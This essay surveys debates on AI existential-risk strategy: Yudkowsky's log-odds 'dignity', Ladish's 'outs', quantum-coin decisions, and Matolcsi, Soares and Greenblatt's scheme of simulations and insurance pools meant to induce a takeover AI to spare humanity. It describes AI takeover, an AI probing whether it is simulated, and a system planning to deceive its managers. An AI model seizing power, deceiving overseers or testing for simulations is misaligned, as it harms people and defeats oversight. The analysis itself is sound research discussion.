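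He also objects that people who make one convenient assumption go on to assume away each new unpleasant fact they meet. He makes the same complaint in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber wants to help a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods, and Coral, a security expert, tells her that the company's system is hopelessly insecure. Amber proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, since she can't win otherwise. Coral asks whether Amber says this often, and says she could "maybe, maybe" imagine a person doing it once in a lifetime.

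The arithmetic supports Coral. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.3^5, or 0.24%. The damage is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five are true 12% of the time. Probability theory also doesn't set a limit of one assumption. Two independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true, which is far better than one at 30%. The claim that people make many such assumptions without counting them is about psychology, and Yudkowsky supports it only with his own observation.

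Yudkowsky raises two further factual objections. First, he thinks that schemes in this field nearly always work less well than they seem to on paper, as in rocketry and computer security. If a scheme seems 40% likely to work, he gives it no real chance, and even one that looked certain to him might work only half the time. Second, he thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because the people who invent them dismiss objections with "we're all doomed anyway", and partly because they use up resources that more realistic work needs.

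Harm is easy to include in the rule. Suppose a scheme adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival in the 5% of worlds where its assumption is true, and subtracts 2 in the other 95%. Its expected gain is 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9 percentage points, but someone who takes the assumption for granted would count only the 20-point gain.

But a scheme can't lower the chance of survival by 2 percentage points where that chance is already below 2%. If someone puts survival in those other worlds at 0.1%, the scheme can lose at most about 0.1 points there, which leaves an expected gain of about 0.9. The argument from harm is therefore weakest against the most pessimistic people, who have the most reason to be tempted by such schemes. Against them, Yudkowsky has to rely on his claim that the 20-point gain is an illusion. If the scheme would add nothing, even a tiny amount of harm is enough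 to reject it.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to lying. His imaginary reader suggests telling the public that everything is fine, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody, including other good people, can learn anything from what they say. If an unexpected chance of survival then appeared, they would have to persuade people they had already deceived to work with them. Lying would therefore do its harm in the worlds where humanity could still survive.

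Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pictures surviving worlds differently. In *Success without dignity*, he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He thinks AI systems of roughly human ability may be easy to align. Companies might also train some systems to find faults in others, for ordinary commercial reasons. Safe systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and help people with research, security and monitoring.

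Karnofsky thinks most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the fact that no nuclear weapon has exploded since 1945 except in tests. He expects society to handle AI badly too, with weak standards, imperfect security and reckless people even in the best companies. But he doesn't think this makes disaster certain, since flawed protections can still work, just as a bed net with holes may still prevent malaria.

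He considers three common objections to his optimism: AI may surpass human ability too quickly, even human-level systems may develop dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile systems may be able to defeat many safe ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but the combined risk could still be high. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, humanity would have only about a 22% chance of escaping all three.

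The disagreement affects what people should work on. If survival requires a miracle, the best work may be to buy time and support brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks many smaller things could also help, such as computer security, industry standards and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that some people prefer the first view because they don't enjoy that kind of work.

### Playing to your outs

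Yudkowsky calls any improvement in humanity's odds "dignity" and hopes that aiming to "die with dignity" will keep people working when success looks almost impossible.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and should try to improve its odds, but he finds the slogan "die with dignity" depressing because it reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly identifies her "outs", the cards that could still win her the game, and plays so that drawing one will be enough. If 2 of the 40 cards left in her deck are outs, she plans for the 5% chance of drawing one next, even if this means losing sooner the other 95% of the time.

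The player knows she will probably lose, so she can plan for an out without believing it will come. Ladish says he is not asking anyone to assume some unlikely scheme will work. Since nobody has a list of humanity's outs, he thinks playing to them may mean spending most of the time looking for them, by searching for alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would slow the race to build AI.

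He does defend one kind of assumption. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. This is consistent with the rule for expected gain, as long as the calculation uses the others' real probabilities. Suppose a plan needs three independent things, each with a 20% chance. Raising one of them to 30% increases the plan's chance of success from 0.8% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.4 points. Someone who took the other two for granted would count the gain as 10 points and might pass over better work.

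The most common objection in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is that Magic players know which cards are in their decks, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity could survive. People who play to the outs they can think of may therefore destroy other outs without noticing. For example, someone who sees a reckless plan to delay AI as the only out might pursue it and turn governments against the researchers who would have found a better one. A commenter added that if one out is that things go less badly than expected, ordinary sensible play is usually better than a gamble.

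Another objection is that an action that improves humanity's chances can also do great damage in other ways, whereas in a game a narrow win is always better than a loss. The commenter who raised this thought that a drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%. A person who asks only whether the step is the best available out will take it in both cases. Ladish had written that most violent or crazy plans are unlikely to work. The commenter replied that the question is whether, when every plan has a very low chance of working, the plans with the best chance might be crazy ones.

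Ladish says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. Both think people should keep their real estimates and avoid desperate schemes, but they seem to picture the surviving worlds differently. Ladish expects that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody identified a way to win and followed it, while Yudkowsky expects a surprise that nobody planned for. Searching for specific routes to survival makes sense if Ladish is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, it is better to build skills, trust and resources that would be useful in many situations. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared this second approach to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are.

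In practice, the gap may be small. Ladish admitted in the comments that he knew of no outs at the time and was working on things an out might require, which is also general preparation.

Ladish thinks too few people are trying to come up with good plans, and he mentions a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. A critic answered that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by even a few readers who take "outs" as permission to gamble could outweigh the better work of many others.

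### Dignity as log odds

The odds of survival are the probability that humanity survives divided by the probability that it doesn't. Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of these odds:

Log odds = log2(p / (1 − p))

With a logarithm to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A bit can be worth very different amounts of survival, depending on the starting point:

| Odds of survival before | Odds after doubling | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
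|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1000 | 1:500 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1:100 | 1:50 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 1:2 | 1:1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 2:1 | 4:1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 100:1 | 200:1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In the drone dialogue, Amber hopes that more effort could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that good advice might reduce the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. That is an improvement of more than two bits, but the chance of success is still 0.0005%.

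Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in "Death With Dignity" and disliked most of its words, but he liked its use of log odds because it can help optimists and pessimists agree about the value of a discovery. He imagines a great success in alignment research that lowers his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The improvement is ten percentage points for Christiano and only one for Yudkowsky, but in log odds it is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit is 3.3 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten, though with ten dials you may still have no hope of opening it.

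One commenter gave a mathematical reason to expect such agreement. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its research exceeds some threshold T, and that this quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an average of m and a spread of s. The natural logarithm of the odds of survival is then (m − T)/s. Raising the average quality by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds whatever T is, so an optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will agree on how much the improvement helps. But this result depends on the logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.23 bits to the log odds for someone who gives survival an even chance, and 0.60 bits for someone who thinks the threshold is four standard deviations above the average.

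People who try to maximise the average log odds of survival can choose the worse option. A critic in the comments compared a situation where humanity's chance of survival is 0.5% with one where it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The second is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%, which would save 550 out of 100,000 Earths instead of 500. Yet its average log odds are lower, at −8.3 compared with −7.6.

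The same problem could discourage people from learning the truth. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.55%, and a study would reveal whether it is really 0.1% or 1%. The log odds are −7.5 before the study and will average −8.3 after it, so someone who wants the highest average will refuse to read the results, even though they could help people choose better projects.

Choosing projects by their average gain in log odds can also direct effort to the wrong worlds. Suppose the odds of survival are equally likely to be 1:1000 or 1:2. One project would add three bits if the odds are 1:1000, another would add one bit if they are 1:2, and neither would help in the other case. The first project has the higher average gain, 1.5 bits compared with 0.5, but it adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the overall probability of survival, while the second adds more than 8.

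Defenders replied that dignity only reframes the usual goal of making survival as likely as possible, and that it is meant to guard against wishful thinking. One pointed out that people measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. This answers the critic as long as people work out the overall probability of survival before converting it to log odds. A higher probability always means higher log odds, so the same action is then best by both measures. The problems arise only when someone calculates the log odds in each world separately and averages them.

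Another defence compared the measure to gambling with a limited amount of money. Someone offered a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of losing it should refuse if they expect more bets later. Ten such bets in a row would give them a 99.9% chance of going bankrupt. Betting small amounts lets them keep playing, and people who improve humanity's odds a little at a time may likewise be able to build on each improvement. The critic was not fully convinced, because anyone who expects a long run of improvements should already be more hopeful today.

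Yudkowsky treats some bits as more valuable than others. He writes that he worked hardest when he thought humanity had about a 50% chance and has eased off since. This fits the table, where a bit is worth most near even odds. If humanity's chance is p, a small improvement raises it by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. In a LessWrong discussion about planning for different AGI arrival dates, one user suggested multiplying the probability of each date by this quantity.

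The result can be very different from planning for surviving worlds. Here are invented figures for three kinds of world, assuming that a person's work adds the same small number of bits in each:

| Kind of world | Credence | Chance of survival | Share of surviving worlds | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 99% | 60% | 2% |
| In the balance | 20% | 50% | 30% | 62% |
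| Hard | 60% | 5% | 9% | 35% |

Most surviving worlds are ones where survival was easy. These worlds matter most when someone plans her savings, but her work would make little difference in them. When she chooses her work, she should think mostly about worlds that could go either way, and more about the hard worlds than the easy ones.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) uses a similar approach. He describes a series of scenarios with less and less support for safety work, and estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% in the best to 75% in the worst, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He recommends working mainly on two scenarios between these extremes. In one, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power to use for reducing the risk.

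### Copying the survivors

A careless civilisation may gain nothing by writing a plan just because surviving worlds have plans. Suppose 200 worlds out of 1,000 contain careful civilisations and 800 contain careless ones. Careful civilisations usually write plans and careless ones usually don't, but in this example the plans themselves do nothing:

| | Worlds | Worlds that survive | Chance of survival |
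|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a plan | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Careful, without a plan | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Careless, with a plan | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Careless, without a plan | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Of the 160 surviving worlds, 112 (70%) have a plan. Humanity survives in 43% of the worlds with a plan and 6% of those without one. But if a careless civilisation writes a plan, its chance of survival stays at 5%. If all 1,000 civilisations had to write one, 160 would still survive.

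The d in the rule for expected gain therefore has to be the difference that an action causes. Comparing worlds where people wrote plans with worlds where they didn't isn't enough, because those worlds differ in other ways too. People need to explain how the plan would help, for example by getting researchers to start early on problems that take a long time to solve.

Once careless civilisations start writing plans for show, finding a plan also tells an observer much less about how careful a civilisation is.

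*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives the example of websites that require capital letters, small letters and numbers in every password. Coral says their designers are blindly imitating "impressive-looking mistakes" from other sites. The rule allows "Password1!" but rejects a string of four unrelated words, which is harder to guess. Customers and investors are impressed anyway, because they take the inconvenience as a sign that the company cares about security.

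Measurements of progress can go wrong in a similar way. *Playing in the dark* recalls the "Whiz Kids", analysts at the US Defense Department during the Vietnam War, who tracked casualty statistics, the number of air missions and the ratio of enemy to American deaths. The figures improved, but the United States lost the war. The essay warns that AI safety researchers may come to rely on benchmarks and other tests because they produce scores, even though these don't show how close anyone is to the real goal.

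Dignity could become a measure of this kind too. Yudkowsky gives the example of Chris Olah, whose research into what happens inside neural networks might one day allow somebody to warn the managers of an AI project that their system may be planning to deceive them. Yudkowsky expects the managers to find reasons to go ahead anyway, but he thinks it would be more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without one. By his definition, the warning adds dignity only if it improves humanity's odds of survival. If it has a 1% chance of making the managers stop, and stopping has a 10% chance of saving humanity, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of survival. If the managers would go ahead regardless, and nobody else would act on the warning, it adds nothing, even if every surviving world had a warning just like it.

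## When it could matter that other branches are real

When people choose between projects by expected gain, it usually doesn't matter whether the worlds in the calculation are real Everett branches or only possibilities, but two proposals seem to need the branches to be real. One is to make large decisions with quantum coins, so that humanity survives in some branches even if it dies in others. The other is for survivors to reward AI systems that spare people, in the hope that AI systems in less fortunate branches will behave well too. If the other worlds are only possibilities, nobody actually survives in them or gives out rewards.

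### Splitting the timeline

Suppose a government has to choose between two AI policies. One is safe and the other will kill everyone, but the evidence about which one is safe is evenly balanced. The answer depends on facts of computer science that are the same in every branch.

If officials choose policy A, humanity survives in all the branches that follow or in none of them. They could instead fire a photon at a half-silvered mirror, and follow A if it passes through and B if it bounces off. On Everett's view both outcomes happen, each in branches with half the total weight, so humanity survives in one half or the other, whichever policy is safe.

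| | Surviving weight if A is safe | Surviving weight if B is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Choose B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Quantum coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin doesn't change the average, which is the probability of survival. It only replaces a gamble on all the branches with the certainty of saving half of them.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed using quantum randomness to make real decisions, so that different branches would face different dangers from AI. The decisions would have to be large enough to change those dangers. Choosing the colour of a house with a quantum coin would achieve nothing, because an AI that kills everyone in one branch would do the same in the other. One suggestion was for a large grant-maker to let a quantum measurement decide whether it invested in OpenAI. Another was to spread quantum randomness widely,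 for example by supplying it to websites that generate random numbers, and hope that some of it mattered. The writer guessed that such projects might need less than $10 million to start.

The proposal lowers humanity's chance of survival whenever people have some idea which option is better. If the officials are 60% confident that A is safe, choosing A gives humanity a 60% chance of survival, while flipping an even quantum coin gives it 50%.

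### Is half the branches better than an even chance of all of them?

The coin helps only someone who values survival in some branches at more than their share of the total weight. Suppose she values an outcome at the square root of the surviving share. Survival everywhere is then worth 1, in half the branches 0.71, and nowhere 0. Choosing A is worth 0.5 on average, so she prefers the coin, which is worth 0.71.

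She would accept a much lower chance of survival in order to decide by coin. Suppose deciding by coin causes so much disruption that humanity survives in only 26% of the branches instead of 50%. The square root of 0.26 is 0.51, which is still above the 0.5 she expects without the coin, so she prefers the coin even though it nearly halves everyone's chance of living. She also prefers an even coin when she is 60% confident that A is safe.

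People who find the preference attractive often compare it to cases within one world. A commenter on the proposal imagined a runaway trolley threatening several of a person's relatives, and thought the person might care a little about whether at least one survives, apart from how many survive on average. Others compared humanity to the Mona Lisa. They argued that a perfect second copy would be worth less than the original, so perhaps it matters most that humanity exists somewhere.

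Many people would also rather lose half of humanity for certain than take an even chance of losing everyone. But they have a practical reason, since the surviving half could have children, rebuild the cities and remember the dead. Survivors in one branch can't repopulate another, so when the survivors and the dead are in different branches, much of the reason for avoiding the gamble disappears.

The coin guarantees both that humanity survives in some branch and that it dies in another. If it is good in itself that at least one branch survives, it is arguably also bad in itself that at least one is destroyed. Someone who gives both equal weight has no reason to use the coin.

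She also can't ignore weight and count branches instead. If every extra copy of a happy world added its full value, she could do more good than any charity by measuring the spins of atoms. Each measurement would divide the world again without making anyone's life better.

### The argument for following the weights

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who accepts many worlds will treat branch weights as probabilities. David Wallace's proof builds on this argument. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defended the idea that weights measure how much a person should care about each of their successors. On her account, someone who knows the weights isn't uncertain about what will happen, because they know every outcome will happen.

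A simplified version of the argument uses two equally weighted outcomes, "up" and "down". One bet pays $100 for up and another pays $100 for down. Under either bet, branches with half the total weight contain a person with $100, and the rest contain a person without it. If the bettor doesn't care which outcome comes with the money, she should value the two bets equally.

Now suppose up has weight 1/3 and down has weight 2/3. Whenever the result is down, the experimenter can make a further measurement that divides that branch into two of weight 1/3 each, and pay the same prize in both. There are now three branches of equal weight. A bet on down pays in two of them, so she should treat it as a two in three chance. This step requires her not to care about the extra division, as long as it doesn't change what anybody receives.

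The same kind of reasoning applies to the two AI policies:

1. After the measurement, the officials in the branch where the photon bounced off are supposed to follow B. Their evidence is still evenly balanced, so they would be just as happy to follow A.
2. If they don't mind, the officials before the measurement shouldn't mind either. Following A in one branch and B in the other is therefore no better than following A in both.
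3. Following A in both branches is the same as choosing A, apart from a pointless measurement.

The quantum coin is therefore worth no more than choosing A.

The key premise is in the first step, where the officials consider only what will happen in their own branch. Wallace's proof also assumes that a person's preferences between actions depend only on how those actions affect the branch she is in. The philosopher Huw Price objected that many worlds gives people something new to care about, namely how good and bad outcomes are distributed across all the branches. People already care about how wealth is distributed within a society, as well as how much there is, without being considered irrational.

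If the officials after the measurement share this concern, the first step fails. They know that their counterparts are following A, so they have a reason to follow B, and the coin is better than choosing A. The proof doesn't show that such people are inconsistent. But they would have to choose a policy for the sake of a pattern that nobody in any branch will ever see, even though everyone they are responsible for would have the same chance of dying.

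### Quantum noise may already have split the decision

Even people with this preference may gain little from the coin. If a committee is almost evenly divided, quantum noise may already lead it to choose differently in different branches, by affecting its members' brains or who was born and joined the committee. If it would choose A in 70% of the branches by weight and B in 30% without a coin, that split is worth 0.69 on the square-root measure, compared with 0.71 for an even split.

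The coin adds more if the committee would otherwise have chosen the same way in almost every branch. With 99% for A and 1% for B, the value without the coin is 0.55. But such agreement normally means that the committee had good reasons for its choice, so randomizing would often lead to a worse one.

Someone who only wants at least one branch to survive has even less use for the coin, because any weight on the safe policy is enough.

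### How survivors could reward an AI they never meet

The other proposal gives people in surviving branches something to do for the rest. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi supposes that humanity succeeds in some branches, builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, and comes to control a large part of the universe. He suggests that the survivors use a small fraction of their resources as follows:

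1. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over the world. If necessary, the survivors could use real planets and hide the rest of the universe behind fake stars.
2. When an AI takes over in one of the simulations, they watch what it does.
3. If it leaves people alive and free, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and changes its own program so that it will protect those people for at least a billion years, they give it ten planets in the real universe.
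4. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, they stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that really has taken over the world can't easily tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants only to make paperclips, and that by sparing humanity it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If p is its credence that it is in a simulation, it should spare humanity when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

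Nothing has to travel between branches for this to work. A shop assistant may treat every customer well because any of them could be an inspector who hands out bonuses, so ordinary customers benefit without giving a bonus themselves. In the same way, the survivors reward only the AI systems in their own branch, and an AI in a failed branch spares people because it might be one of the systems they reward. Writers on LessWrong call arrangements like this acausal trade, because each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do, though neither can affect the other. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly so that a future AI could read it as evidence that people would really run such simulations.

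He doesn't think the scheme makes an AI takeover safe. An AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals might still use weapons that kill billions of people, because it would value being first more than a few planets. The AI might also dismiss the idea of a simulation, or want something so cruel that no decent survivor would give it.

Matolcsi considers a better bargain with an AI that wants only to survive. The survivors could ask it to hand over power to a new AI that shares humanity's aims and will protect the old one. They would guarantee its survival if it did so, give it a 50% chance if it only left people alone, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did harm. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of being in a simulation, and is sure it would survive outside one, its overall chances of survival are 100%, 75% and at most 62.5%. Commenters pointed out that many other simulators could make competing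 demands on an AI that reasons this way, and Matolcsi agreed that he had been too hopeful.

### What the AI would charge

Ten planets may be far too little, because sparing humanity could delay an AI as well as deprive it of one planet. An AI that had to keep the Earth fit for people couldn't turn the whole planet into a factory for spacecraft. Matolcsi uses the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. After allowing for alien civilisations that might take some of the rest, he estimates that the AI would lose at most one hundred-millionth of what it could have had for each year of delay. He believes enough people would contribute for the survivors to offer one ten-millionth.

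Soares, who thinks schemes like this are very unlikely to save anyone, objected that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Suppose humanity survives in a billionth of the branches by weight, and its survivors run a trillion simulations for each branch they control. An AI that counts copies of itself will think it is 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as real. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about how much material it can turn into paperclips across all branches. The survivors still own only a billionth of that material, however many simulations they run.

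Soares first took this as a reason to reject the offer, because he thought the survivors were asking the AI to give up its universe. He withdrew that part of the objection after Greenblatt pointed out that they wanted only a planet. In Greenblatt's example, there are two universes of equal weight, and the AI gives up less than one hundred-millionth of its own and receives one millionth of the other, for a net gain of almost one millionth of a universe. Greenblatt thinks such an AI only needs to predict that the survivors will keep their side of the deal, and the survivors only need to predict what the AI will do. Simulations are then one way to make these predictions. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but he would keep the simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason ideally.

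### How much would reach a lost civilisation?

Soares's more serious objections concern who the survivors are. People in branches that split from ours recently remember us, or are almost the same people as us, so they have the strongest reason to help. But if our civilisation fails, he expects nearly all of them to be dead too. Branches that split off long ago may contain more survivors, but those survivors have an enormous number of lost civilisations to think about and no special connection with ours.

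He adds that distant survivors would struggle to work out which civilisations had really existed and died. They could easily imagine civilisations that might have existed, but most of these would have practically no weight in any branch. He compares this to gas that started out squeezed into one corner of a box. A physicist who looks at the box much later can easily describe a typical arrangement of the molecules, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards, so it is far harder to pick one that would.

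This uncertainty can be measured in bits. If the survivors can't tell which million of eight million equally plausible lost civilisations were real, they are three bits short of the precision they need. Each real civilisation then receives an eighth of what it otherwise would, because the rest goes to civilisations that never existed.

The figure of 2^75 that Soares uses elsewhere in the discussion is roughly the number of stars a civilisation might control. With it, we can estimate how many stars the survivors could pay on behalf of each lost civilisation:

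stars = 2^75 × (surviving weight / lost weight) × share spent × 2^−k

Here k is the number of missing bits. The first two rows of the table follow Soares's examples, and the others change his figures.

| Surviving weight for each unit of lost weight | Share of resources spent | Missing bits | Stars paid per lost civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | One millionth | 0 | 38 million |
| One billionth | Everything | 50 | 0.03 |
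| One tenth | One millionth | 50 | 3 |
| One tenth | Everything | 1,000 | practically none |

In the first row, the survivors could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of about a billion lost civilisations and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Different branches of the survivors would then help different civilisations, so none would be left out. The formula gives each lost civilisation a quadrillionth of a universe. Soares gives a smaller figure, a quintillionth, which would still be about 38,000 stars.

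The second row is closer to what he originally expected. He guessed that survivors would be at least 50 bits short even if they used the resources of whole stars on the problem. With that shortfall, they couldn't offer a single star even if they gave everything they had. He thought a shortfall of 1,000 bits was also quite possible, in which case no realistic number of survivors would help.

Whether an offer is enough also depends heavily on how much the AI would lose. Three stars would more than compensate an AI for one planet, but an AI that loses a hundred-millionth of its universe through delay would need about 380 trillion stars, which is more than the amount in even the first row of the table.

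### Could the AI tell that its own world is real?

Matolcsi replied that the AI faces the same uncertainty as the survivors. It sees a planet with a certain gravity, creators with two eyes, and a company run by a particular person. It has no list of the civilisations that really existed, so it can't check whether its own is one of them.

Suppose there are 128 plausible civilisations, of which only four really existed and lost to an AI. The survivors can't tell which four, so they lack five bits of information. They simulate eight of the 128, chosen at random.

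If an AI can't tell real civilisations from merely plausible ones either, it knows only that it is one of 12 AI systems, eight of them simulated, so its credence that it is in a simulation should be 8/12, or 67%. That is well above the 9% at which it should accept the offer of ten planets.

If the AI can tell that its civilisation is one of the four real ones, there are four real cases and, on average, only 0.25 simulations of those civilisations. Its credence that it is in a simulation falls to 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, and it refuses. The missing bits therefore hurt the survivors only if the AI is better than they are at recognising which civilisations are real.

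The AI's goals don't need to match the simulated AI's either. It might want paperclips while the simulated AI wants gold obelisks, but each has to decide without knowing whether it is the one that will be rewarded. If the survivors choose the simulated AI's goals at random from those that such systems really have, an AI with any of those goals can expect the same bargain.

Soares first answered that an AI should favour the simplest explanation of what it sees. An ordinary branch that began with the Big Bang explains the AI's observations, while a simulation requires the same physics plus some way to pick out this simulation from all those the survivors could have run. Matolcsi thought picking out the Earth in its branch takes just as much information as picking out a computer on some other planet.

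They agreed to bet on the dispute and let judges decide it, but while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that his argument about the missing bits was wrong. The survivors' simulations take place in a real branch of substantial weight, whatever the survivors know about other branches. The survivors could also wait until a nearby alien civilisation was about to lose control of its AI, and use that case as their example. As long as no AI could tell which case it was in, every AI could expect to gain by accepting.

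Another commenter still doubted this, because an ideal reasoner might see that its world was too typical of real branches to be a simulation. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence. This is why Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out. The proposal therefore depends on an AI that is intelligent enough to defeat humanity and take the argument seriously, but not intelligent enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

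Soares's concession didn't make him much more hopeful, and he still tells people to expect "oblivion" after an AI takeover. If survivors can reach an AI before it kills its creators, they don't need to hide. They could offer it one star for the creators and another as a reward. He thinks the most likely buyers would be aliens in our own universe, and that an AI that expected them might scan people's brains and store them for sale. Some buyers would be kind, but others might want human minds for their own purposes.

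### Greenblatt's insurance pool

Greenblatt thinks a larger group may be humanity's best hope of payment. Imagine three planets, each with a 50% chance of losing to its own AI. Before they know the outcome, the inhabitants all agree that any planet that succeeds will pay up to a thousandth of its future resources to save people on those that fail. If the risks are independent and the payments work, people die only if all three planets fail, a 12.5% chance.

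Soares's main doubt is whether the risks are independent. If alignment is equally hard for everyone, all three planets succeed or all three fail, and the pool leaves the risk at 50%. Ben, who thinks humanity survives almost everywhere or almost nowhere, would gain little from a pool whose members faced the same problem with the same abilities.

Greenblatt replied that it would be enough for a few civilisations to succeed. He thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours fail, even if the facts about alignment are quite bad. If 0.1% succeed and each gives up a thousandth of its resources, they can offer about a millionth of a universe for each civilisation that fails. That is 100 times what he estimates an AI would give up by sparing people. Soares thinks it much more likely than Greenblatt does that almost all civilisations like ours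 fail together.

They also disagree about whether competent civilisations would join the insurance pool. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour and asks healthy people to share the cost of his treatment. They may give him money out of kindness, but they have no reason to insure him. Greenblatt answers that people could have joined the pool at age ten, before anyone started smoking.

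That answer relies on updateless decision theory. Under this theory, a person should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned certain facts, even if those facts now make the policy a bad deal for her. A civilisation that has already succeeded knows that it no longer needs insurance, but it honours the agreement because it would have wanted one while its future was uncertain. Soares accepts that some promises work this way. But he compares this one to a contract that becomes void if anybody reads the small print, since a competent civilisation has to ignore what it knows about its own competence when it decides whether to join.

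Greenblatt argues that humanity can offer stronger civilisations something in exchange for their help, so nobody has to trick them into it. Humanity might turn out to be one of the successful members of the arrangement, and would then have to help the others. He understands Soares to give humanity a 15% chance of survival, and at those odds success is a real possibility.

### Would the survivors keep the promise?

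A promise is useful to a paperclip maximizer only if someone will keep it. One commenter on Matolcsi's post doubted that people today can bind their descendants. A child may swear to spend all his money on comic books if he becomes rich, but as an adult he will probably ignore the promise. Matolcsi thought he might keep it if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of his fortune.

The descendants may also see the payment as a waste. Matolcsi admits that someone who simply wants as many happy lives as possible should reject the trade, because it gives up ten planets in one branch to save one in another. He favours it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. After the discussion, he weakened his promise. If humanity succeeds, he will argue for something like the scheme and help to pay for it, provided nobody has found a serious new objection and the cost is still small.

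Doubt about whether the survivors will hand over the planets raises the minimum offer the AI should accept, but doesn't necessarily end the deal. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, an offer of ten planets is worth five to it. It should then accept only if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is above 1/6, or about 17%, instead of 9%. The survivors could restore the original threshold by offering 20 planets.

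A victorious AI could also run simulations of its own and reward young AI systems that ignored humanity. Matolcsi thinks it would have to offer them more than the survivors do. Some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up more than one for it.

### Do the survivors have to exist?

The survivors could be in the same universe as the AI rather than in another Everett branch. Greenblatt's three planets are all in one universe, and aliens in a distant galaxy who succeeded at alignment could compensate the AI just as well. Matolcsi's offer could even influence an AI in a universe with no survivors, if the AI mistakenly thought there might be some. But if alignment is too hard for anyone anywhere, no one will ever compensate the AI, and an AI that knows this has no reason to spare people.

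One commenter argued that an updateless AI might cooperate even then, because it would honour a bargain that looked good before it knew whether any survivors existed. Another participant cared only about the real world and saw no reason to benefit worlds that turned out not to exist. An AI might have either attitude. If it cares only about what is real, the bargain may be worth making only if surviving branches exist.

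People have continued to discuss the idea. The title question of a May 2025 post was whether civilisations should randomize if one survivor can rescue the others, which combines the proposal for payment with the one for quantum coins. A February 2026 post that linked to Matolcsi's was about whether AI systems that seek reward would respond to distant incentives.

If payment works, the coin is useful even to someone who values branches strictly in proportion to their weight. If officials choose A without the coin, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies in every branch, leaving nobody to pay. If they use the coin, half the branches survive for certain, and people there can pay to have humanity spared in the other half. People would then be alive in every branch, although an AI would control half of the branches. The survivors would also know a great deal about the people they were trying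 to save, because the two halves split recently.

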